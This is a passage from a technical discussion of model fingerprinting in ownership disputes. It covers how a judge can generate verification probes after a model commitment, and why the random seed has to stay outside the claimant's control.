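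Fingerprinting allows a simpler remedy, because the probes can be generated after a dispute arises. Liu and colleagues suggest that the owner commit only to the model in advance, and that the judge later generate the probes by a fixed procedure. The procedure should specify the starting images, target classes, margin, number of probes and threshold, or the owner could try many versions and report the best. It also needs a random seed that the owner cannot choose.

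*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) shows the danger of a known seed in a different setting, checking large matrix calculations. When the seed was known in advance, a result that was wrong by half its size passed the check. When the seed was instead derived from the submitted result's hash, a code that changes unpredictably with the slightest edit, the check caught all four corrupted results in the test. A hash of the committed model could set the seed for probes in the same way. But an owner could still make tiny changes to the model until the hash produced a convenient seed, so it is safer for the judge to draw a random number after the commitment. The judge should also run the independent models on the finished probes, because an owner who trained the source model to have easily transferable boundaries could still influence the probes that an honest procedure produces.
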